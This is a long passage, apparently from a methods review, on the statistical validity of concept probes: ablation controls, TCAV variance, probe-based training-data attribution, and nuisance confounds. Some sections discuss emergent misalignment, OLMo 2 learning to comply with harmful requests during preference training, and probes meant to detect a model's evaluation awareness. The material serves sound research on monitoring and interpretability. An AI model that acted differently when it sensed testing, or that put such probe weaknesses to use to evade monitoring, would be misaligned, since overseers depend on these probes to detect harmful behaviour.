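Deleting a random direction has little effect partly because activations barely vary along it. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) fitted directions to scores for the state of mind expressed in 636 sentences. These directions accounted for 1.6% to 4.8% of the activations' total variance across five models, while random directions averaged 0.05% to 0.26%. Deleting a learned direction therefore changes the activations much more than deleting a random one, whatever the learned direction represents.

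*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that two common controls address different parts of this problem. A shuffled-label direction is fitted to the same examples by the same procedure, but with the labels scrambled, so it tests whether the procedure alone could produce the effect. A covariance-matched direction is drawn at random, favouring the directions in which activations vary most, so it tests whether any typical direction would have the same effect.

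As a control, Zhao deleted directions fitted to shuffled labels. For one model, deleting the real direction cut a retrained probe's R² from 0.791 to 0.499, while deleting a shuffled-label direction left it at 0.789. This is good evidence that the fitting procedure alone didn't cause the drop. But the shuffled-label directions held much less variance than the real one, so this comparison doesn't show what deleting an equally prominent direction would do. Zhao also appears to have fitted the real direction on all the sentences, including the test sentences, which could exaggerate the drop.

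Some controls are flawed because they overlap with the concept. *SteerCheck* (2026) describes a control for matched pairs that averages the pairs' differences after flipping each one's sign at random, and warns that the result can stay aligned with the real direction. By a rough calculation, more pairs wouldn't help, because averaging with random signs shrinks the shared part of the differences and the pair-specific noise at the same rate. If the shared part makes up 20% of the average squared length of a difference, the squared cosine between the control and the real direction will be around 0.2.

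The number of random draws matters more for matched controls than for plain ones. In 2,560 dimensions, 99% of plain random directions have a squared cosine below 0.3% with the concept direction, so draws differ little in how much they overlap with it. Another option in *SteerCheck* is to draw control directions from the span of the eight directions of greatest variance. If the concept direction also lies in that span, the squared cosine averages 12.5%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. It would be below 1% in about one draw in five and above 30% in about one in eight.

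Published studies often use too few draws to measure this spread. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that deleting a random subspace during training reduced a model's misaligned behaviour by 0.7%, with an interval from −7.0% to 7.6%. The interval covers three training runs that all used the same random subspace, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary with other subspaces. The paper also notes that it didn't compare its subspace with others that the model uses equally heavily. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used 20 directions for each of three controls, one of which matched how much the steering disrupted unrelated prompts. All three had average effects near zero, but 20 draws give only a rough estimate of the most extreme 2.5% of effects.

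Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, faced a similar choice when disabling attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Xu picked random heads from the same layers, since layers differ in how much they affect the output, and recommends at least five seeds if disabling random heads has a large effect. Five seeds can show a wide spread but are too few for a small p-value. *Refit the Probe* drew 500 random directions at the same layer, which allows p-values as low as 0.002. Because random directions seldom correspond to anything the model represents, it would also be useful to add a placebo that erases an unrelated but real concept with a similar share of the variance.

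## Attributing predictions and behaviour to a concept with a noisy direction

Researchers also use concept directions for attribution, to estimate how far a concept is responsible for a model's behaviour. They may ask whether stripes contribute to an image classifier's "zebra" predictions, or which training examples taught a language model to comply with harmful requests. In both cases they estimate the direction from a limited set of examples, and its errors carry over into the attribution.

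### Counting the inputs that a concept pushes up

Kim and colleagues' method for the first kind of question is called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. Let h be a picture's activation at one layer, and let g(h) be the score that the later layers compute from it for the class "zebra". The gradient ∇g(h) lists how fast that score rises as each number in h increases. As before, the concept vector v comes from a probe that separates stripes from random pictures. The picture's sensitivity to stripes is

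S = ∇g(h)·v,

and the TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. A score near 1 means that a small step toward "striped" raises the zebra score for almost every picture, and a score near 0 means that it almost never does. A score near 0.5 means that the step has no consistent effect.

Suppose activations have two numbers and we have five zebra pictures. We fit the concept vector twice, using different random pictures each time.

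| Picture | Gradient | S with v = (0.8, 0.6) | S with v = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (2, −2) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 5 | (−2, 0) | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.8** | **0.4** |

The two vectors are only 16 degrees apart, but the TCAV score halves. Pictures 3 and 4 have sensitivities close to zero, so a small change in the vector reverses their signs. These two pictures count as much as picture 1 because the score doesn't depend on the size of a sensitivity.

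### More random examples steady the vector, but not always the score

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much these results depend on the random examples. They kept the concept examples fixed, increased the number N of random examples, and measured a vector's variance as the sum of the variances of its entries. They proved that for large N this variance falls as 1/N, so ten times as many random examples give a tenth of the variance.

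They then tested this on images, tables and text, and on models that combine images with text, using 10 to 300 random examples. They summarised many of the results with curves of the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that would remain however many random examples were added. For one layer of ResNet-50, the curves give the following values.

| How the vector was fitted | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 | Reduction |
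|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.126 | 7-fold |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.498 | 1.6-fold |

A pure 1/N law would give a 30-fold reduction. The difference of means comes fairly close, but the support vector machine hardly improves, probably because TCAV's usual implementation fits it with a randomised optimiser, which adds its own variation.

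The variance of the TCAV score often levelled off too. The fitted curves imply that the score's standard deviation would never fall below about 0.04 for the same ResNet-50 layer with logistic regression. The limit was 0.15 for one layer of a film-review classifier, and 0.31 for the concept "male" in a small network that predicts income. With a standard deviation of 0.31, one run could easily give 0.3 and the next 0.7.

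Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline inputs such as pictures 3 and 4. Suppose the noise in S has a standard deviation of 2/√N. An input with a true sensitivity of 0.1 then has a 69% chance of a positive sign at N = 100, 84% at N = 400 and over 99% at N = 2,500, so its sign settles as N grows. If the true sensitivity is zero, the chance is 50% at any N, because shrinking the noise doesn't change how often S falls above zero. Having many borderline inputs doesn't help much either, because they all use the same vector and their signs tend to flip together, as those of pictures 3 and 4 do.

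This argument gives a permanent floor only for sensitivities of exactly zero, since the sign of any nonzero sensitivity eventually settles. But between 10 and 300 examples, inputs with sensitivities close to zero look much like those at zero. Part of the floor may also come from the vector, which stopped improving too in some of these experiments.

### Averaging several runs, or softening the vote

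Kim and colleagues dealt with the variation by repeating the procedure with new random pictures and averaging the scores. Averaging s independent runs divides the variance by s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the results when the goal is a stable TCAV score. For a stable vector, for example to steer a model, they recommend using the difference of means and putting all the random examples into one fit.

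The formula does not account for the fact that all the runs share the same concept examples, often about 50 pictures. The average over runs can therefore be very stable and still reflect peculiarities of those pictures.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue against splitting the examples among runs, because each run then has a noisier vector. If an input's true sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero when one vector uses all the examples, its sign comes out positive 97.7% of the time. With the examples split among four runs, the sensitivity is only one standard deviation above zero in each, and the sign is positive 84% of the time. The average over the four runs is therefore closer to 0.5 and has a higher variance than the result from the single vector (0.033 against 0.022). Splitting does help with a neutral input, where using four runs cuts the variance from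 0.25 to 0.06.

Their alternative is to fit one vector and replace the all-or-nothing vote with a gradual one:

score = the average over inputs of Φ(κS/τ).

Here τ, estimated separately for each input, is the standard deviation of S across refits of the vector on new examples, and Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier for AUROC. An input with S far above zero still counts as almost 1, but one with S near zero counts as about 0.5. A very large κ gives the original TCAV score. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given no prior information about it. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same mean as an average over s runs and, under their model, no larger variance.

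If each entry of the vector in the five-picture example has a standard deviation of 0.2, then τ is 0.28 for picture 3 and 0.57 for picture 4. With κ = 1, both pictures count as 0.76 under the first vector and 0.24 under the second. The scores under the two vectors are 0.70 and 0.50 respectively, so the difference is half as large as before.

The new score reduces the problem with neutral inputs but doesn't remove it. The vote of an input with zero true sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.50 with the original method, 0.22 with an average of five runs, 0.18 with the matching κ and 0.29 with κ = 1. These values don't fall as N grows, because dividing by τ magnifies S exactly as fast as the noise shrinks.

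Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on ten attributes and ten species in a set of bird photographs, refitting the vectors 250 times in each setting. The matching κ had the lowest variance and the original score had the highest. Every method's variance fell with more examples, though more slowly than 1/N, so it need not level off completely. The gradual vote barely changed how the concepts ranked, and it can't correct a vector that represents the wrong concept. When they built the reference vector so that each species counted equally, many of its scores changed considerably.

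### What a meaningless concept scores

A probe fitted to two sets of random pictures also produces a vector with a TCAV score. To screen out meaningless concepts, Kim and colleagues typically did 500 runs and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version of this test that compares the concept's scores with those of vectors fitted to pairs of random sets, and requires p < 0.01.

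Both versions are weak because they compare averages. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 is highly significant. Comparing the average with that of random vectors doesn't solve this, because random vectors may average 0.5 while their individual scores are anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If someone picked 50 random pictures, called them a concept and reused them in every run, the scores would tend to cluster around some value other than 0.5, and the meaningless concept would pass the test.

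*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) found that this happens in practice. The paper tested pairs that should be unrelated, colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark", and every pair was significant under the t-test. It proposed a permutation test instead, which checks how often vectors refitted to scrambled labels score at least as far from neutral as the original vector. With this test and the paper's own sensitivity measure, the false-positive rate was 5% for colours and 13% for textures, and zero after correction for multiple tests. A concept's score has to be compared with the spread of the scrambled scores, which can't be read from their average.

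If the gradients for a class all point in similar directions, almost any vector gives nearly every input the same sign, so even a concept with a perfect score may not differ significantly from the scrambled vectors. For example, if a fifth of the scrambled vectors score exactly 0 or 1, a concept with a score of 1 would have a p-value of 0.2.

Pfau and colleagues also questioned whether the gradient accurately predicts the effect of a real change. If it does not, steadier vectors would not fix the error. They trained a classifier on tissue images in which cancerous tissue had higher contrast, then changed the contrast of individual images slightly. TCAV's sensitivities had a rank correlation of −0.09 with the resulting changes in the prediction. When they instead moved the activation a fixed distance along the vector and recomputed the output, the correlation was 0.85.

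One can also test TCAV on a classifier whose basis for its predictions is known. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one feature of skin lesions, such as a network of pigment, on images balanced for six other features. TCAV identified the right feature for 11 of the 16 and failed on all four classifiers that used a transformer. When they retrained a classifier with another seed, the rank correlation between the two sets of concept scores averaged only 0.32.

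They also trained a classifier on shuffled melanoma labels, so it had nothing real to learn. Its largest TCAV effect was still 83% of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers, above their limit of 25%. TCAV uses only the sign of each response, so a classifier whose output barely responds to anything can score as high as one that responds strongly. Two other attribution methods had ratios of about 2%, but the shuffled classifier's outputs varied very little, and adjusting for that raised the ratios to 45% and 47%. A shuffled-label classifier therefore shows how large a score a method gives when the classifier has learned nothing, in addition to the noise from the direction that random vectors show.

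### Ranking training examples with a probe

The second kind of attribution traces a behaviour to the training data. The direct test would remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do this for each of several hundred thousand examples. Influence functions estimate the answer from gradients. If φ is a number that measures the behaviour and L(z) is the model's loss on training example z, then giving z slightly more weight in training changes φ in proportion to

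−∇φ · H⁻¹∇L(z),

where both gradients are with respect to the model's weights. The matrix H describes how the total training loss curves around the trained weights. An example scores high if learning from it pushes the weights in a direction that increases φ.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, used a probe's score on a test input as φ. The usual choice is the loss on one particular response, which tends to pick out training examples with similar wording. Kowal and colleagues also showed how cheaper probe-based rankings follow from their formula if one simplifies it step by step:

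1. Ignore the curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix.
2. Assume that a weight change that shifts the training example's activation shifts the test input's activation in the same way. This leaves −v·∇L, with the gradient now taken with respect to the activation.
3. Replace that gradient with the difference between two activations, one for the response y in the training data and one for the response y′ that the model would have written. The result is the projection difference, v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].
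4. Leave out the model's own response. The result is the vector filter, v·a(x, y), which is an ordinary probe score without the constant.

The last step can reverse the ranking of two examples. With v = (0.8, 0.6), suppose that in the first example the response in the data has activation (3, 1) and the model's own response has (2.5, 1). The vector filter gives 3.0, but the projection difference is only 0.4, because the model already writes something similar. In the second example, the response in the data has activation (1, 2) and the model's own has (−1, 1), so the vector filter gives 2.0 and the projection difference is 2.2. The second example would probably teach the model more, but the vector filter ranks it lower.

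The simpler methods are much faster. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to compute H⁻¹. The simplifications are drastic, so the evidence for these rankings comes from retraining. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned language models on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, removed the examples with the highest scores, and retrained. Concept Influence did best on all four. The simpler methods were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions. When the data consisted of maths problems with mistakes and the trait was "evil", the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

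*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effect of filtering the training data. Retraining a large model to check such estimates is often too expensive, so *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which the responsible examples are known in advance. Existing methods did consistently worse on it when the data contained repetition or distracting examples.

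### Retraining OLMo 2 without the suspect examples

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) applied the idea to a problem that nobody had deliberately introduced. The paper studied OLMo 2 7B, an open language model whose developers released its training data. One stage of training used 378,341 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as preferred. Before this stage, the model refused harmful requests, but afterwards it sometimes complied if the request came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

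The researchers built a direction from 150 prompts on which the model's behaviour had changed, by averaging the differences in activation between the harmful response and the refusal. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected response's activation from the preferred one's, then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the direction. The pairs near the top included some in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

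Then they removed the top pairs, or swapped their labels so that the other response became the preferred one, and repeated this stage of training. The table shows how often each retrained model gave a harmful response to 120 other prompts, with 100 responses per prompt. The baseline rate was 7.63%. The baseline was also a retrained model, according to *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the version of the study published by Aranguri's company, Goodfire.

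| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| Probe direction | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| Language model judging toxicity | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |

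The main results are a 63% reduction from removing 30,000 pairs and a 78% reduction from swapping them. Interpreting both requires the random row. Removing random pairs should make little difference, but the three rates range from 6.67% to 8.18%. Together with the baseline, they have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so two single training runs could easily differ by 2 points by chance. The study's error bars, mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 points, come from resampling the prompts and don't include variation between training runs.

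Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs brought the rate almost 4 points lower than removing random pairs did, so the probe's pairs very probably contributed to the behaviour. The evidence that the probe ranks pairs better than the alternatives is weaker. Its best result from removal, 2.86%, is within the noise of the gradient method's 3.10% and the judge's 3.48%. The probe was clearly cheaper, at about $30 for the full ranking, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

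Swapping labels at random reduces the behaviour more than removing pairs at random. Swapping 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate to 4.96%, probably because it weakened this whole stage of training, which produced the behaviour. Accuracy on a maths benchmark also fell, from 72.5% to 68.5%. The probe's reduction from swapping is 67% relative to random swaps, instead of 78%, and its reduction from filtering is 57% relative to random removal, instead of 63%. Several random runs for each number of pairs would make these comparisons much more reliable.

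A language model judged which responses were harmful. It agreed with a human on 90.6% of 500 responses, half of which it had labelled harmful. Its error rate of about 9% in that sample is larger than the harmful rate of 7.63%, but its errors matter less than this suggests because it can have wrongly labelled few ordinary responses as harmful. If it had done so for more than 1.66% of them, it could not have produced a harmful rate as low as 1.66%, unless its errors differed between models.

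Twenty language models had written the responses, and Xiao and Aranguri also tried removing all pairs that involved the four most suspect models. Choosing the four by the probe direction lowered the rate to 2.33%. When they used the toxicity judge instead, they got four other models, and removing those lowered the rate to 3.03%. Harmful pairs may have come from many of the models, or removing this much data may reduce the behaviour regardless of which models are chosen. Removing four models at random would help distinguish these explanations.

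Ranking by toxicity requires the harm to be visible in the text, which it isn't always. In subliminal learning, for example, a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested three gradient-based methods for filtering such data. Filtering individual tokens with an influence function that approximated the curvature well removed a significant part of the effect, while the two simpler methods did little. Filtering whole examples was less effective for every method.

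### When removing the top examples changes nothing

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet and fitted probes for two concepts, snakes and the boundary between a finely detailed region and a smooth one. They used a gradient-based method to rank the training images by their importance to the probe's predictions. Then they removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images, retrained the classifiers and fitted new probes, which were as accurate as the old ones. They concluded that networks learn a concept from many examples, not a special few.

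The result also has less interesting explanations. The test sets were small, with 170 images for snakes and 20 for the boundary concept. Each boundary image accounts for 5 points of accuracy, so a moderate loss could go unnoticed. More fundamentally, the new probes were still trained on about 2,200 snake pictures. A network trained without any snake images might still detect scales and coils well enough for a probe to identify snakes, in which case no amount of filtering would lower the probe's accuracy.

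Random removal is the right control when filtering seems to work, but explaining a result of no change requires a removal that ought to have an effect. For example, Konz and colleagues could have retrained the classifiers on data with every snake removed. If the probes' accuracy had still not fallen, the experiment could not have shown which images the concept depended on.

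## Testing whether the score follows the concept or something correlated with it

Two probes can be equally accurate and still measure different things. In Klein's restaurant example from the first section, T stands for praise of the service and N for praise of the food. The scores T and T + 0.6N both have an AUROC of 1, but only the second changes when someone rewrites the verdict on the food.

When scores are noisy, the worse measure can have the higher accuracy. If both scores have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC depends on how often the verdicts on service and food agree in the test reviews.

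| Reviews in which service and food agree | AUROC of T | AUROC of T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 0% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

When praise for food usually accompanies praise for service, a probe for praise of service makes fewer mistakes if it uses both, so a fitting method that minimises mistakes will give the food some weight. When the two are unrelated, the food only adds noise, so it helps to train on data in which the concept and the nuisance are uncorrelated. However, Kumar and colleagues proved that a maximum-margin probe can use a nuisance even when doing so does not improve its accuracy.

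### Editing only the nuisance

Klein measured how large the problem is for four pairs of concept and nuisance:

- praise for a restaurant's service, with praise for its food as the nuisance
- surgeons versus nurses in short biographies, with gender as the nuisance
- negative sentiment in Amazon reviews, with negation words such as "not" as the nuisance
- negative sentiment in Amazon reviews, with first-person words such as "my" as the nuisance

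The probes read the activations of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair and model, Klein fitted 70 kinds of probe, using ten combinations of method and settings at each of seven layers. The concept and the nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training examples.

The main test uses texts edited so that only the nuisance changes. Crowd workers had already rewritten the restaurant reviews to reverse the verdict on the food. For the biographies, a language model swapped first names, pronouns and gendered nouns. For the Amazon reviews, it replaced phrases, such as "doesn't work" with "fails". Two language models judged each edit, and Klein kept only those that both accepted, between 41% and 93% of the total. Placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

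Klein used three main measures:

- **Nuisance sensitivity** is the average change in the score when only the nuisance changes, divided by the gap between the two classes' mean scores. The score T + 0.6N has a sensitivity of 0.6. A value of 1 means that the edit moves the score as far as a change of class would.
- **Leakage** is how well the score predicts the nuisance among examples with the same value of the concept. It requires labels for the nuisance but no edits.
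- **Conflict AUROC** is the ordinary AUROC for the concept, computed only on examples where the concept and the nuisance disagree, such as female surgeons and male nurses. It is a stress test, and a high value doesn't prove that a probe is valid. A score of −N, which ignores the concept altogether, would be perfect on these examples.

The table shows nuisance sensitivity when the concept and the nuisance agreed in 90% of the training examples. The first range covers probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best. The other columns show the sensitivity of the probe each selection rule picked on development data, averaged over three training samples.

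| Concept and nuisance | Model | Equally accurate probes | Chosen by AUROC | Chosen by conflict AUROC | Chosen by conflict AUROC, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.54–0.83 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Service, food | Gemma | 0.25–0.63 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Surgeon, gender | Qwen | 0.09–0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Surgeon, gender | Gemma | 0.11–0.33 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
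| Sentiment, first person | Qwen | 0.11–0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment, first person | Gemma | 0.06–0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment, negation | Qwen | 0.03–0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment, negation | Gemma | 0.02–0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

On Qwen, changing a person's gender moved the scores of the 65 equally accurate occupation probes by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 1% to 6%. Probes with higher AUROC were not consistently less sensitive to the correlated attribute, since the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Testing only whether a probe responds to the concept doesn't identify the sensitive probes either, because all the most accurate restaurant probes responded almost fully to edits of the service verdict, including those that also responded strongly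 to the food.

In the two Amazon settings, the probes' sensitivity to negation and first-person words came from how those words correlated with sentiment in the training sample, not from their natural association with it. Negation words occur in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. Yet when Klein sampled training data with the same correlation for each, the probes picked up first-person words at least as much as negation.

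Klein's edits are imperfect. The two judges often disagreed, and one was the model that had written many of the edits. Two other language models read 100 accepted Amazon edits and rated 12% to 22% of those involving negation as wrong, usually because the edit had changed the opinion or its strength. The probes ranked almost the same regardless of which edits Klein kept, so these errors probably affect the size of the sensitivities more than the comparison between probes.

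### Weaker correlations and balanced data

An agreement rate of 90% corresponds to a correlation of 0.8, and 70% to a correlation of 0.4. At 70%, the gender sensitivity of the most accurate Qwen probes fell to between 0.01 and 0.14, but their food sensitivity was still between 0.15 and 0.54. Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation between two concepts in their generated sentences. Their probes tracked each concept equally well at correlations up to 0.5 and less well above that. A moderate correlation may therefore do little harm to some probes, but Klein's restaurant results show that 0.5 isn't a safe limit for all probes.

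Balanced training removed most of the average sensitivity, but some remained for the restaurant reviews because the service and food directions in the activations are similar, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83. Suppose praising the service moves an activation by (1, 0) and praising the food moves it by (0.7, 0.7). With balanced data, the effect of food cancels out, so the difference of class means is (1, 0). But praising the food still moves the score by 0.7, or 70% of the gap between classes. A probe could avoid this by using the direction (1, −1), which is orthogonal to the food direction but may be noisier.

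Large changes in individual reviews can also cancel out, leaving an average near zero. With balanced training on Qwen, food edits typically changed the restaurant score by an average of 7% of the class gap, but by 25% ignoring sign, because some reviews' scores rose and others fell. A researcher who cares about individual verdicts should therefore report both numbers.

### Choosing a probe by the conflicting cases

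Most researchers choose the layer and settings that give the highest AUROC on development data. Choosing by conflict AUROC instead lowered nuisance sensitivity in every case where the usual choice was clearly sensitive. AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average, and by 0.020 in the worst training sample. This rule requires nuisance labels on the development data, but no edited texts.

The gain was larger when the candidates included probes fitted after erasing the nuisance from the activations. The rule then selected one of these probes every time. Sensitivity to the nuisance fell by between 0.04 and 0.34, while average performance dropped by at most 0.007. The restaurant probe on Qwen still had a sensitivity of 0.34, so the best available probe isn't necessarily a good one.

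The drop in performance can be much larger when the nuisance is highly predictive. In an extra setting, the concept was whether an online comment was toxic, and the nuisance was whether it mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. For last-token probes, choosing by the conflicting cases cut sensitivity from 0.67 to 0.09 but also lowered AUROC by 0.156. Part of that drop occurs because the probe relies less on mentions of these groups, which it should never have used. If real comments have the same correlation, though, the probe will make more mistakes on them.

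### When format or vocabulary gives the answer

Some datasets make it especially easy for a probe to separate the classes without detecting the concept. Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, are usually trained to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat prompts, which also differ in layout. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, then had a language model rewrite chat prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as evaluation. Rewriting prompts in a formal tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

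Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of context and layout, and the error on rewritten prompts fell to 7.2%. Balanced data can therefore remove a reliance on layout, but this result doesn't show that the new probe detects evaluation. The casual prompts labelled "evaluation" were opening lines from a dataset of dialogues, and nothing in them suggested a test. The probe classified 100% of them as evaluation, so it had probably learned to recognise the dataset. It also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, although researchers use those prompts for testing.

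If a nuisance variable always coincides with the concept, no analysis of the same data can separate them. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took deductive, inductive and abductive questions each from a different benchmark. A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. When they used regression to remove the effects of the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance. They concluded that format explained all of the separation.

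Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the benchmark's identity also removed the label. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three types of reasoning. The experiment shows that the original 100% accuracy is no evidence for such a representation, but it doesn't show that the model lacks one. Testing whether it has one would require several benchmarks for each type of reasoning, with some held out.

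Vocabulary can cause the same problem. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes that detect malicious requests by removing the words that best predicted the label. Across several language models, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, which is strong evidence that the probes depended on those words. A probe with no information would score 0.5, but these probes ranked nearly all the harmless requests above the malicious ones, so reversing their sign would give an AUROC above 0.90. The edited texts must therefore still differ systematically, perhaps because removing the words changed the two classes in different ways. A fairer test uses malicious and harmless requests with the same vocabulary, which the paper also tried. In a pilot study, training on such pairs made the probes more robust.

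### The wording of the contrasting prompts

Researchers sometimes build a concept direction from two sets of prompts they write themselves, so the wording is another possible nuisance. Noël, in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested this for evaluation awareness. He wrote six introductions that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and put the same tasks after each. Each of the 36 pairs of one evaluation and one ordinary introduction gives a direction, which is the difference between the mean activations under the two. He measured how well each direction separated 400 other prompts, labelled as testing or ordinary use. Each direction's score was the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer.

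The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the 36 combinations. All three use the same evaluation introduction, which describes a monitored trial.

| Ordinary-use introduction | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
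| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first wording would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one using the third would report that they are less aware. Across all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about model size, and both of their correlations fall within the range Noël found.

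With only four models, even a correlation of 0.94 isn't statistically significant. Noël therefore checked whether the slopes were just noise from the choice of scoring prompts. He split those prompts in half at random, and the 36 slopes from one half had a correlation of 0.78 with those from the other. The slopes are therefore a stable result of each wording on these four models, though they may not hold for other models. The correlations also ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive for six sizes of Qwen3 and four sizes of OLMo 2.

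### Why more wordings help and more test items do not

To find out what the scores depend on, Noël split their variance into parts. One part is the average difference between models, which is what a researcher wants to measure. Others come from the wording, the test items, and interactions between these factors and the models. A wording-by-model interaction means that the models' order changes with the wording, and an item-by-model interaction means that it changes with the test items. For the four Qwen2.5 models, the average difference between models accounted for only 0.8% of the total variance.

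The reliability of a comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(wording × model)/k + σ²(item × model)/n + σ²(residual)/(kn)],

where k is the number of wordings and n the number of blocks of test items. Noël's results imply that if we set the variance between models to 1, the wording-by-model variance is about 47 and the item-by-model variance about 3.5. With one wording and unlimited items, the last two terms disappear but the 47 remains, so the reliability is 1/48, or about 0.02. With unlimited wordings and the four blocks of items in the study, the remaining error is 3.5/4, and the reliability is about 0.54.

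Adding items doesn't average out the introduction's effect on each model, because the same introduction comes before every item. Using more wordings of the introduction helps because their effects differ and partly cancel. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would give a reliability of 0.8 if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. With the smaller differences he measured among the Qwen2.5 models, no number of wordings would reach 0.8 without more items. These estimates are rough because they depend on so few models. On OLMo 2, differences between models made up 13% of the variance, and ten wordings would be enough.

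### How well a meaningless direction scores

In the scoring set, the "testing" prompts were artificial multiple-choice questions, while the others were real user requests. A bag-of-words classifier separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, helped by words such as "choice" in one group and "write" in the other. Any direction that responds to format or source could therefore score well.

Noël measured how well a meaningless direction would do on these prompts. He took 204 pairs of contrasting prompts released by one of the earlier studies and flipped the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging. This removes the intended meaning but keeps the same texts and procedure. The directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. They can score this high because the two sets differ in many directions at once, and because the score uses the best layer and ignores the sign,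 so an AUROC of 0.5 is the wrong baseline.

Sign-flipped directions can still overlap with the real one, which would make this baseline too strict. The overlap should be small here, because the difference from a single pair had a cosine of only 0.14 with the direction from the full set. Still, the result doesn't show that the models lack evaluation awareness. Noël also corrected the other earlier study for the advantage of picking the best layer, and its correlation with model size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. He couldn't run the meaningless-direction test on that study.

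### Concept vectors for images

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) found similar problems with concept vectors for 148 kinds of object in ResNet-50. For horses, for example, the researchers trained a probe, then collected horse-free pictures that it had wrongly labelled as horses. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other horse-free pictures and tested it on pictures of horses. Averaged over all the objects, the second probes were 74% accurate, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The two vectors for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

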